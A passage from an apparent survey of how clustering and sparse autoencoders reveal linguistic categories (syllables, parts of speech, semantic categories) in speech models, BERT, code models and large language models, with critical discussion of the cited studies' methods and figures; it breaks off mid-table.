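With this many clusters, purity and mutual information are bound to be high, so the differences between systems are more informative than the values. Visser and colleagues chose layer 22 because it best matched syllable labels, so the labels had some influence on the result. ZeroSyl has fewer than 10,000 clusters because the researchers merged 885 that contained silence, which raised inverse purity from 20% to 32%. They identified these clusters as one of the two main branches of a hierarchical clustering.

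They then trained a language model on the cluster numbers alone and tested it on pairs of spoken sentences, one of them ungrammatical. It chose the correct sentence 60.5% of the time, compared with 59.1% for Sylber's clusters, 56.4% for SyllableLM's and 50% for guessing. When they increased the training data to 60,000 hours, the syllable clusters did better on grammar than SpidR's finer units, but SpidR's units remained better for telling real words from invented ones.

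It isn't always clear which linguistic unit a system has found. *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?* (2025) compared the output of two word-finding methods with the words and syllables in English audiobooks. One method's output matched syllables better than words overall, while the other's matched words better. Many English words have only one syllable, so the same segment often counts as correct in both comparisons.

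Finding the boundaries is only part of the difficulty. *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering* (2025) tried several clustering methods on words in English and Mandarin. Even the best combination of vectors and clustering method stayed below 90% purity. Controlled experiments that varied the vectors and the clustering separately showed that the vectors caused the limit, so a better clustering algorithm alone would not remove it. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to syllables and to Afrikaans and French. It starts from the true word boundaries, because systems that find them without labels still perform poorly, and for true words and syllables it sets $K$ to the correct number of types. A linguist working on an undocumented language would not have the true boundaries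 or the correct number of types.

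## Word clusters in BERT

Written text is already divided into words, so researchers can study which words a model groups together without first searching for units. Google trained BERT to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. BERT is a transformer, so a word's vector can incorporate more of the sentence with each layer, and the vectors for *break* as a noun and *break* as a verb can end up far apart.

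In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered these vectors without first choosing categories to look for. They asked people to name the clusters, then compared the clusters with standard linguistic categories.

### Clustering 210,000 words of news

They drew 250,000 sentences at random from news published in 2018, about 5 million words. That was far too many for hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of vectors. They estimated that 200,000 vectors need about 400 gigabytes of memory. So they removed words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class words such as articles and prepositions. This left about 210,000 occurrences.

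They ran the sentences through BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and saved the vector for each remaining word at every layer. BERT splits many words into smaller pieces, so they averaged the vectors of each word's pieces. They then clustered each layer's vectors separately using Ward's criterion, stopping at 1,000 clusters, with an average of 210 occurrences per cluster.

The filter affects what the clusters can show, because words that occur two to ten times in 5 million are fairly rare, and many are names. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) tried a sample with the same range of frequencies and noted its large share of proper nouns. Common function words, such as *the*, *of* and *which*, were missing.

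### What people saw in the clusters

Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer. They saw each cluster's words, with the more common ones printed larger, and the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) to be meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters in the tree (75.9%) would each make a meaningful group if combined.

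Fleiss' kappa for the first judgement was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed on about 92% of the clusters, but two people who each say "meaningful" 87% of the time would agree on about 78% by chance. The score compares each annotator with the consolidated answer, which the annotators' answers had helped to decide, so agreement between annotators was probably lower.

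The 87.1% is hard to judge without a control. Annotators could call a cluster meaningful because of any semantic, grammatical or spelling similarity, and people are good at finding links between words. Dalvi and colleagues don't report mixing in groups of randomly chosen words to see how many the annotators would accept.

The annotators produced 174 labels (an appendix gives 183). Of these, 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and only one syntactic, for words at the start of a sentence. The low syntactic count doesn't show that BERT's final layer contains almost no syntax, because annotators were instructed to look for a semantic name before a syntactic one, and the filter had removed the closed-class words. The number of semantic labels can also grow easily, since each country or sport can have its own.

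One cluster of decimal numbers contained percentages, as in *9.6%*, and another contained amounts of money, as in *9.6 billion Euros*. The two were siblings in the tree, so the next merge would have combined them. A part-of-speech tagger gives both the same tag, cardinal number, and Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT treats numbers in more varied ways than the tag suggests. That seems right, but the separation may depend heavily on the neighbouring words. A percent sign follows the percentages, *million* or *billion* follows the amounts of money, and even an untrained transformer mixes some information from neighbouring words into each vector.

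Another cluster contained *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* together with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *Nanny*. Dalvi and colleagues labelled it "feminine roles" and took it as a sign of gender bias, because the sentences didn't say whether the housekeepers were women. However, all these words also relate to homes and caring for people, so it would help to know whether *Grandpa* and *butler* were in the same cluster.

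### The 90% rule

Human annotation is slow, so Dalvi and colleagues used an automatic test to compare all 1,000 clusters with existing categories. A cluster $C$ matches a category $z$ if at least 90% of the occurrences in the cluster belong to it:

$$\frac{|C \cap z|}{|C|} \ge 0.9$$

A cluster of 210 occurrences reaches the threshold if at least 189 of them have the same tag. The left-hand side is the purity of a single cluster, and the result is the share of clusters that reach the threshold. A cluster with 89% nouns counts the same as one with 20% because both fall below it.

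| Category | Example | Matching clusters in the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | past-tense verb | 297 (30%) |
| Casing | initial capital | 229 (23%) |
| Semantic tag | month of the year | 96 (10%) |
| Supertag | word that takes a noun phrase to its right and forms a prepositional phrase | 87 (8.7%) |
| Chunk | first word of a noun phrase | 63 (6.3%) |
| WordNet, a dictionary database | word for food | 39 (3.9%) |
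| First word of a sentence | | 35 (3.5%) |
| Shared letter sequence | | 20 (2.0%) |
| LIWC, a list of psychological word categories | word about family | 15 (1.5%) |
| Suffix | *-est* | 5 (0.5%) |

The rows overlap because one cluster can match several categories. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that match on casing consist of named entities, so many of these 229 clusters are probably groups of names that happen to be capitalized.

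When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that matched a tag rose from 30% to 50%. They interpret this as evidence that BERT has learned the broader classes and doesn't strictly follow the finer ones. Some clusters mix singular and plural nouns, or different forms of verbs, which supports this interpretation. But merging tags can never lower the share of matches, because a cluster with 90% past-tense verbs also has at least 90% verbs. If every word had the same tag, all the clusters would match.

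For the same reason, the rows don't measure how much more BERT groups words by one kind of category than by another. There are about 1,270 supertags and fewer than 50 part-of-speech tags, and a cluster is less likely to reach 90% when the tags are finer. But the number of tags isn't the only factor. Chunking has only 22 tags and still matched fewer clusters than supertags did, perhaps because a chunk tag depends on the word's position in its phrase.

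### Seven models

Sajjad and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, dropped the human annotators and applied the automatic test to seven transformers, in a method they call ConceptX. They kept about 25,000 different words that occurred at least ten times and used ten occurrences of each. Common words were therefore included this time, but had no more weight than rarer ones. For each model, they report the share of clusters across all layers that match at least one category.

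| Model | Any category | Part of speech | Part of speech, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 17% | 39% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 13% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 18% | 43% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 16% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 17% | 42% |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 66.0% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4% | 24% | 47% |

The 13% for cased BERT is lower than the 30% in the earlier study mainly because it is an average over all layers, and the sample of words was also different. Better models don't always have higher overall scores. XLNet did better than BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, but matched fewer categories.

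In most of the models, clusters matched spelling, WordNet and LIWC best in the lower layers, and parts of speech, chunks and supertags best in the higher layers, around layers 8 to 10. ALBERT varied less across layers, probably because all its layers share the same weights. In XLNet and mBERT, the grammatical matches dropped sharply in the last layers, which Sajjad and colleagues attribute to those layers adapting to the training task.

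WordNet and LIWC assign a word to the same categories whatever the sentence, as Sajjad and colleagues point out, whereas part-of-speech tags depend on context. Once a layer separates *break* the noun from *break* the verb, its clusters will agree less with a list that treats them as one word. Agreement with WordNet and LIWC can therefore decline in the higher layers without those layers losing word meaning.

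Many of the clusters that failed the test combined two or three categories, such as country names and the related adjectives. If a cluster may use up to three part-of-speech tags to reach 90%, 60% of clusters pass for mBERT and 65% for XLM-R, but only 38% for cased BERT. Sajjad and colleagues write that a combination of three categories can explain a majority of clusters, but their figures support this only for the multilingual models.

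### Why the multilingual models score higher

Clusters from XLM-R and mBERT appear to match linguistic categories far better than clusters from the other models, but much of this difference comes from how the two models split words. A multilingual model has one vocabulary of word pieces for many languages, so it builds more English words from short fragments. On this news text, mBERT produced 13% more pieces than cased BERT.

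A simple calculation shows why this creates clusters. Give every piece a random code of length 1, treat the codes as orthogonal, and represent a word by the average of its pieces, as Dalvi and colleagues did. Two words of two pieces each, with none in common, are a squared distance of 1 apart:

$$\left\lVert \tfrac{a+b}{2} - \tfrac{c+d}{2} \right\rVert^2 = 1$$

If they share the piece $b$, the distance falls to

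$$\left\lVert \tfrac{a+b}{2} - \tfrac{c+b}{2} \right\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Words that share a fragment start out closer together, whatever they mean. Sajjad and colleagues show a BERT cluster of words containing *ace*. It counts as a match because "shared letter sequence" is one of the categories. Up to 48% of clusters matched this category, and the share matching suffixes ranged from 1% in cased BERT to 25% in XLM-R.

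The merged parts of speech give a better comparison. XLM-R leads RoBERTa by 22 points on the overall score but by only 4 on merged parts of speech. mBERT still leads the two English BERT models by about 10 points. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that harder training tasks, such as handling many languages, make a model learn more grammar. Spelling could also explain some of this, since a cluster of words ending in *-ly* will mostly contain adverbs. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because grammatical matches peak in the higher layers, where spelling clusters are less common.

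### A misprinted formula

The formula that Sajjad and colleagues print for a match doesn't fit the rest of their paper. It counts the words that a cluster $C$ and a human category $z$ have in common and divides by $J$:

$$\frac{\sum_{w' \in z} \sum_{w \in C} \delta(w, w')}{J} \ge \theta$$

Here $\delta(w, w')$ is 1 if the two words are the same and 0 otherwise, $\theta$ is 0.9, and $J$ is defined as the number of words in the human category. Taken literally, this definition means that a cluster matches "noun" only if it contains 90% of the nouns in the sample. That is practically impossible, because each cluster has about 250 occurrences and the sample has thousands of nouns. But a cluster with all twelve months and 238 unrelated words would match "month".

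The results can't have come from this version of the formula. An appendix gives the example of a cluster containing only *good* and *great*, which matches "adjective" because more than 90% of its words are adjectives. That percentage is calculated by dividing by the size of the cluster, as in the 2022 BERT study. A later paper on programming code uses the same method and gives the formula with that divisor.

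It is less clear whether the rule counts distinct words or occurrences. Dalvi and colleagues count occurrences, while the ConceptX formula uses sets of distinct words. A cluster with nine occurrences of one noun and one occurrence of a verb would pass with 90% if occurrences are counted, but fail with 50% if distinct words are counted.

### How many clusters?

Neither study found a principled way to choose $K$. In the ConceptX experiments, the elbow method (looking for the point where the curve flattens) failed because the distances inside clusters simply kept shrinking. The silhouette method scores each item by

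$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. This score was highest with only 10 clusters. The vectors therefore seem to have a few broad divisions and no natural set of 1,000 groups.

Sajjad and colleagues tried from 200 to 1,600 clusters and chose 1,000 as a compromise between a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. They knew that this choice affects the score, and they gave the *good* and *great* cluster as an example of a match that means little. Like purity, the score reaches 100% when every occurrence has its own cluster. The trends across layers looked much the same when they repeated the analysis with 600 clusters and with the second sample of rarer words, which supports the trends more than the exact percentages.

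### What a match is worth

Interpreting the 90% rule also requires knowing how often a random cluster would pass it, and neither study reports this. If 60% of the words in a sample were nouns and words were clustered at random, a cluster of two words would pass as a noun cluster 36% of the time, a cluster of five 8%, and a cluster of twenty 0.4%. Chance therefore can't explain matches among large clusters, but it could produce a fair number among small ones.

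Word identity is a more serious alternative explanation. Occurrences of the same word tend to cluster together, and most words nearly always belong to one class, as Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag baseline showed. A cluster containing only occurrences of *Berlin* would therefore pass the test without providing any evidence about grammar. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which clusters BERT vectors by meaning, addresses this problem with a baseline that gives each dictionary word its own cluster.

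BERT's input layer represents each word piece without context, and its clusters matched few grammatical categories. Word identity alone, at least as BERT represents it, doesn't group words by part of speech. More matches appear as the model adds context. But an untrained BERT also adds context, and neither study clustered one, so these results don't show whether the matches depend on training.

Both teams produced the part-of-speech tags, semantic tags, chunks and supertags with classifiers built on BERT. The classifiers in the ConceptX study were 95% to 97% accurate on standard test sets, so ordinary mistakes would change the results little. But if BERT's vector for an unusual verb lies among the nouns, a BERT-based tagger may well label the verb a noun, and the cluster will look purer than it is. Hand-made tags, or a tagger that doesn't use BERT, would avoid this.

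### Changing the training

In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) offer better evidence that training shapes the clusters. They took pretrained models, trained them further on a specific task, and clustered the same text before and after. They used 600 clusters, raised the threshold to 95%, and ignored clusters with five or fewer different words to remove the easiest chance matches.

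In ordinary BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. Further training on part-of-speech tagging raised this to about 84%. Training ordinary BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative lowered the share to below 5% in the final layers, where clusters of words from only positive or only negative sentences appeared. Each comparison used the same text, so the changes must come from the model's weights.

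The 84% is probably somewhat too high, because a BERT-based tagger supplied the labels for a BERT model trained to do the same job. Still, parts of speech dominate the clusters when a model is trained to output them, and account for a much smaller share when it is trained to fill in missing words, even though a probing classifier can recover them very well in that case too. The experiment doesn't show how many of the original 23% would also appear in a network with random weights.

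### Explaining predictions by cluster

Most of this work concerns which categories are visible. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used clusters to explain individual predictions, which led them to test whether a model depends on them. Their method, LACOAT, has four steps:

1. Cluster the activation vectors of the training data, using Ward's criterion and 400 or 600 clusters.
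2. For a new sentence, estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction, and keep the top words that together account for half of the total.
3. Assign each of these words to a cluster with a classifier trained on the cluster numbers.
4. Ask a chatbot to describe what the cluster has in common with the sentence.

A list of important words might show that *trump* mattered to a prediction, and the cluster can also show whether the model treated it as a verb or a surname. In a test with 50 predictions, the judges' combined verdict was that the cluster was relevant in 48 cases and helped them understand the prediction in 44. The chatbot's description helped in 17, including one of the 22 predictions that were wrong.

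Yu and colleagues also checked the clusters against labels from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated with parts of speech. In the last layer of a BERT model trained for tagging, 87% of the clusters had at least 90% of their words in one class. This agrees with the result from Durrani and colleagues, and the labels don't come from a BERT-based tagger.

To test whether a model uses a cluster, the researchers intervened on RoBERTa, which classifies a sentence using the final vector of a special classification token. For each prediction, they subtracted the mean of the most important cluster from that vector and ran the classification again. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

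| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after subtracting the cluster mean | Predictions changed | Predictions changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Random vectors are a weak control. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction the model uses to tell positive from negative. In the sentiment model, however, 95% of the clusters came almost entirely from sentences with one label, so subtracting a cluster's mean also removes most of what distinguishes that label, and accuracy falls to roughly the level of guessing between two answers. The experiment shows that the model uses the difference between the labels and that the clusters contain it. Showing that a particular cluster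 matters would require comparing it with other clusters of the same label. The experiment also provides no evidence about nouns or verbs, since the model never had to use those categories in its answer.

Later versions remove less of the vector. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a projection that removes only the part along the cluster's mean, the same operation Acevedo and colleagues used for syntax. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, measured how much this changed a model's confidence. With LACOAT's clusters, the change was 0.48 to 0.72 for RoBERTa on three tasks, but only 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama 2, which had no extra training on the tasks. The clusters therefore seem to matter most in models that have been trained to separate the labels.

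That paper also addresses the memory problem that had limited Dalvi and colleagues to 210,000 words. It replaces hierarchical clustering with a learned codebook, similar to the one Harwath and colleagues built into their speech network, but leaves the language model unchanged. On the same vectors, hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 words and failed on larger samples. The codebook clustered 500,000 words in nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes, while k-means took seven minutes with 17.5 gigabytes. For RoBERTa, the choice of method hardly affected the results. On news topics, for example, the change in confidence was between 0.72 and 0.73 for all three methods.

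### Clusters in models of programming code

Programming languages avoid one weakness of the BERT studies, because a parser can label every token from the language's rules without a neural network. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied the method to CodeBERT, which was trained on code and descriptions of it, and to two other code models. They took 30,000 programs, excluded extremely common tokens such as *int* and the semicolon, and used k-means to form 350 clusters. For each version of CodeBERT, they counted the clusters in the final layer that reached 90% for a syntactic tag. They also reported coverage, the share of tags that at least one cluster matched.

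| CodeBERT | Matching clusters out of 350 | Tags covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 328 (94%) | 50.0% |
| Trained to label syntax | 341 (97%) | 76.4% |
| Trained to detect compilation errors | 306 (87%) | 34.7% |
| Trained to identify the programming language | 295 (84%) | 12.7% |

The 94% in the first row is far above the 30% for parts of speech in BERT, but the two figures are hardly comparable. In code, a token's form often determines its role, so a cluster of copies of the same bracket easily matches a tag. The 328 matching clusters cover only 36 different tags, about nine clusters per tag, and half of the tags have no matching cluster. The low coverage in the last row partly reflects a larger set of tags, taken from six programming languages.

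The exact threshold made little difference. Before further training, 332 clusters matched at 85% and 314 at 95%.

Sharma and colleagues also changed the programs in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and measured how much the clusters changed. Their index is one minus the average Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens two clusters share divided by the number found in either). It averaged 0.29, with about 0.33 for renaming variables and up to 0.47 for reordering statements. They consider this robust, though at 0.47 a cluster and its counterpart share only about half their combined members. Some of the change could also come from the random starts of k-means.

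They then used the clusters to explain how CodeBERT identified programming languages. Three researchers judged that the most important token explained the prediction by itself in 24.3% of cases, and that the cluster gave a useful explanation in another 37.0%. For example, *<* alone is ambiguous, but its cluster can show whether the model groups it with comparison operators or with the tag that opens a block of PHP code.

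## Parts of speech and human categories in large language models

At most 23% of the clusters in any layer of ordinary BERT matched a part of speech, yet a probing classifier can recover parts of speech very well from the kind of vectors being clustered. Both can be true because clustering depends mainly on the largest distances between vectors, while a classifier can use small ones. This difference between the methods matters more in large language models, whose vectors have thousands of dimensions and encode much besides grammar.

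### Easy to read, hard to cluster

Suppose four activation vectors are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first number represents the topic of the text, 10 for sport and −10 for cooking. The second represents grammatical number, 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The vectors divide naturally into two groups either by topic or by grammatical number.

| Split | Group means | Sum of squared distances | Purity for grammatical number |
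|---|---|---|---|
| By topic | (10, 0) and (−10, 0) | 4 | 0.5 |
| By grammatical number | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 400 | 1.0 |

K-means with $K = 2$ minimizes the sum of squared distances within clusters, so it splits the points by topic. Each cluster then holds one singular and one plural, which gives a purity of 0.5, the lowest possible for two equally common categories. A classifier can label every point correctly with the rule "plural if the second number is above zero".

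Changing the clustering method doesn't help much. Hierarchical clustering first merges the points that share a topic, because they are only 2 apart, while points that share only their grammatical number are 20 apart. K-means stops at the split by number if it starts from (10, 1) and (10, −1), but researchers usually keep the run with the lowest sum of squared distances, which would discard that result. With $K = 4$, every point has its own cluster and purity rises to 1, but the distances still don't indicate that the two plural points belong together.

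Trained networks can have the same imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input. One answer was easy to compute (a weighted sum with a cutoff), and the other was highly nonlinear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The first principal components showed clear clusters for the easy answer and no clear pattern for the hard one.

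The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy question first, since training it on the hard question first narrowed the gap. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found similar effects for features that are more common in the data. A grammatical category might therefore fail to form clusters because it is rare or the model learned it late, even if the model computes it reliably.

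### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes a vector

A classifier can find the direction for grammatical number only if someone supplies the labels. A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without labels. It is a small network that a researcher trains on many activation vectors from one layer, with the language model's own weights frozen. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

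The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses autoencoders in which it is 32 times as long. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, typically a few dozen, and sets the rest to zero. Each entry is one feature, with a direction stored in $W_d$. The reconstruction $\hat h$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its entry in $z$, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the size of the entries. Without any such limit, the autoencoder could copy $h$ into the first entries of $z$.

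Four features can represent the four points exactly: sport (1, 0), cooking (−1, 0), plural (0, 1) and singular (0, −1). For example, the point (10, 1) is 10 times "sport" plus 1 times "plural". Each point has two active features, and "plural" is active for both plural points, whatever their topic. A point can therefore belong to several categories at once, whereas k-means puts it in a single cluster.

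But the autoencoder could also learn one feature for each combination of topic and number, such as "plural in a text about sport". This also gives no error and needs only one active feature per point, so a strict limit on active features favours it. With ten topics, however, combined features would take 20 entries and separate ones only 12, so a short list of features favours separate ones. Whether a researcher finds a feature for "plural" therefore depends partly on these settings.

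The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of features were shared. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder probably misses interpretable features that another would find.

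### Parts of speech as groups of features

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, asked whether each part of speech has its own feature. They used Llama 3 8B and a published autoencoder with 131,072 features for layer 30, close to the output. Their text was GUM, a collection of about 252,000 words from genres such as news, academic writing and social media. GUM comes labeled with 17 part-of-speech tags, so the labels don't depend on a tagger built on the model under study, as they did in some of the BERT work. When the model split a word into pieces, they used the features active on the first piece.

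They linked features to parts of speech in three steps:

1. For each part of speech, train a classifier to separate its words from all others, with a penalty that sets most of the features' weights to zero.
2. Rank the features with positive weights from largest to smallest.
3. Go down the ranking until at least one of the chosen features is active on 95% of the words with that tag. The features chosen so far form the group for that part of speech.

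They then checked the groups on a held-out part of GUM. The table shows nine of the 17 classes. The group sizes are calculated from percentages in the paper's appendix, and the last column from the paper's scores for how distinctive each group is. That column gives the average number of groups, out of 17, with at least one feature active on a word of that class.

| Class | Features in its group | Set-aside words that activate the group | Groups active on an average word |
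|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunctions | 4 | 98% | 3.7 |
| Determiners | 11 | 98% | 2.8 |
| Prepositions | 16 | 98% | 2.8 |
| Pronouns | 20 | 97% | 4.3 |
| Nouns | 34 | 95% | 2.8 |
| Interjections | 38 | 92% | 9.9 |
| Verbs | 52 | 95% | 3.1 |
| Adverbs | 72 | 96% | 4.4 |
| Adjectives | 81 | 94% | 3.1 |

No part of speech in the study had a single feature to itself. The groups of features for each part of speech carry over well to new text, but a typical noun activates about two other groups as well as the noun group. The overlaps often make linguistic sense. Adjective features also respond to nouns, and verb features respond to nouns that look like verbs, such as *drink*.

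The 17 groups contain 498 different features. A classifier that used only these features identified the part of speech of 87% of the words, compared with 88% when it used all the features. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced the 498 with randomly chosen features, accuracy fell to 24%. So the selected features contain most of the part-of-speech information that the autoencoder preserves.

It is less clear how much of this is grammar and how much is vocabulary. English has few coordinating conjunctions, and four features that each respond to one word, such as *and* or *or*, could cover nearly all of them. Bondielli and colleagues make the same point and interpret the group sizes mainly as a measure of how varied the words in a class are. To test whether the classifier was memorising words, they also gave every word a random tag that stayed the same throughout the text. Accuracy fell from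 88% to 54%, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

Another control suggests otherwise, because a classifier trained on the model's input vectors, which contain no information about context, also reached 88%. Real parts of speech correlate with other properties of words, such as their endings and meanings, so a classifier can learn them from word identity far more easily than it can learn random tags. The autoencoder's features at layer 30 did no better than the input vectors, while the ordinary activations at the same layer reached 92%. This suggests that context helps and that the autoencoder loses some of the contextual information. Scoring only ambiguous words, such as *drink*, which can be a noun or a verb, would test this more directly.

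The group sizes also change with depth. The total stayed about the same, at 530 features in layer 2, 501 in layer 15 and 498 in layer 30. But the group for prepositions shrank from 71 features in layer 2 to 16 in layer 30, while the group for nouns grew from 12 to 34. So the pattern of small groups for grammatical words and large groups for content words doesn't hold for every class in every layer. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so some of the change may come from the autoencoders rather than the model. Given what Paulo and Belrose found, a second autoencoder for the same layer could also give different counts. Bondielli and colleagues tested one autoencoder per layer and didn't include an untrained model.

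Other work has looked for single features that respond to a whole word class. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that are active on an unusually large share of words. For many of these features in early layers, a word's class predicted whether the feature was active, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nouns and a broader class of "meaningful" words were good predictors, and verbs were weaker. Such a feature may mark content words in general, a coarser distinction than most part-of-speech tags make.

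### Birds, furniture and typical examples

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used categories that psychologists had tested on people, rather than linguists' categories such as parts of speech. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from studies by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by McCloskey and Glucksberg in 1978. People in those studies had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin is a very typical bird, and *orange* is a more typical fruit than *squash*.

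The researchers compared more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, along with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. For each language model they took the input vector of every item, which ignores context, and the activations in every layer for the sentence "This is a [word]." They ran k-means with $K$ set to the number of human categories and scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information. This is normalised mutual information with a correction for chance, usually

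$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(\Omega; C) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}[H(\Omega) + H(C)] - E[I]}$$

where $E[I]$ is the mutual information expected from random clusters of the same sizes.

The input vectors scored about 0.45 on average, and the best layer of each model about 0.55. A BERT model with 340 million parameters reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of modern models. Both learn from which words occur together, so much of the grouping seems to be recoverable from word co-occurrence, as it was for nouns and verbs. The best-layer scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the human categories to pick the layer.

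A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't explain why its detailed scores are so far below the averages in the main text. An appendix table that should break down the scores for input vectors by model and dataset contains no value as high as 0.3. BERT scores between 0.16 and 0.27, and several large models score near zero. Some values for normalised mutual information are negative, which is impossible, so two columns may be swapped. A correction may leave the ranking of models unchanged, but the values of 0.45 and 0.55 need checking.

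Shani and colleagues also analysed 57 training checkpoints of one model, OLMo-7B. The score rose from near zero after 1,000 steps to about 0.45 by 100,000. The best layer then moved from layer 29, near the top of the network, to layer 23, closer to the middle. The rise in the score is good evidence that training produced these clusters, although an early checkpoint isn't quite an untrained baseline.

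### Where models and people differ

Agreement between the models and people was much weaker on which items are typical of a category. According to the main text, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as *robin* and *bird*, and correlated it with human ratings of typicality. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

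| Vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT, input vectors | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT, best layer for clustering | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, input vectors | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best layer for clustering | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

In BERT, the layer whose clusters best matched the human categories was worse than the input vectors at ranking the items within them. The researchers conclude that language models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their inner structure. The table's caption describes the measure differently, as the similarity between an item and the centre of its cluster, so it's unclear which distance the numbers represent.

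Either way, the test covers only overall distances between vectors. Typicality could have a separate direction that accounts for little of the variance, like the second coordinate in the four-point example. Researchers could check for such a direction by training a classifier on some categories and testing it on others. Without that test, the low correlations show only that typical items aren't much closer than atypical ones to their category's name or centre, and the models may still contain information about typicality.

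Shani and colleagues' third comparison led them to a broader claim, that language models compress information more efficiently than people do. They scored each way of grouping the items by

$$L = I(X; C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{c} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2$$

with $\beta = 1$. The first term is the number of bits that the group $C$ reveals about which item of the set $X$ is meant, and the second is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the mean of its group. Lower is better. The k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories at every $K$ they tried.

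This result follows largely from the procedure. K-means chooses its clusters to minimise the second term, while people formed their categories without knowing the model's vectors. In the four-point example, both ways of splitting the points give a first term of 1 bit. The split by topic has an average squared distance of 1 and scores 2, while the split by number (singular or plural) has an average of 100 and scores 101. The split by number therefore seems very inefficient by this measure, although it is a sensible way to group the words.

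### Curved regions of tokens

K-means favours compact, rounded groups, and a sparse autoencoder builds every vector from a combination of directions. But a category could have another shape, such as a ring around another category. A cutoff along a single direction can't separate the two, and k-means would divide the ring between clusters. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) used a method that allows for such shapes.

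The researchers recorded activations for 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in every layer of nine models, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They used UMAP to reduce each layer's vectors to 50 dimensions while keeping near neighbours together as far as possible. They then used HDBSCAN to find dense regions separated by sparser ones. HDBSCAN doesn't require a value for $K$, but they set a minimum cluster size of 50 tokens. It leaves tokens outside the dense regions unassigned.

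The clustering method assigned a median of only 45% of tokens to a region, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. K-means and Ward's method would have assigned every token to a cluster. The low share may partly reflect the settings, which the researchers took unchanged from work on images.

Clustering the activations produced 9,398 regions in the Llama model and 11,496 in Qwen3 8B, about 300 per layer. Another language model labelled each region using its most frequent tokens, a few contexts and the predicted next tokens.

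| Model | Syntactic | Semantic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
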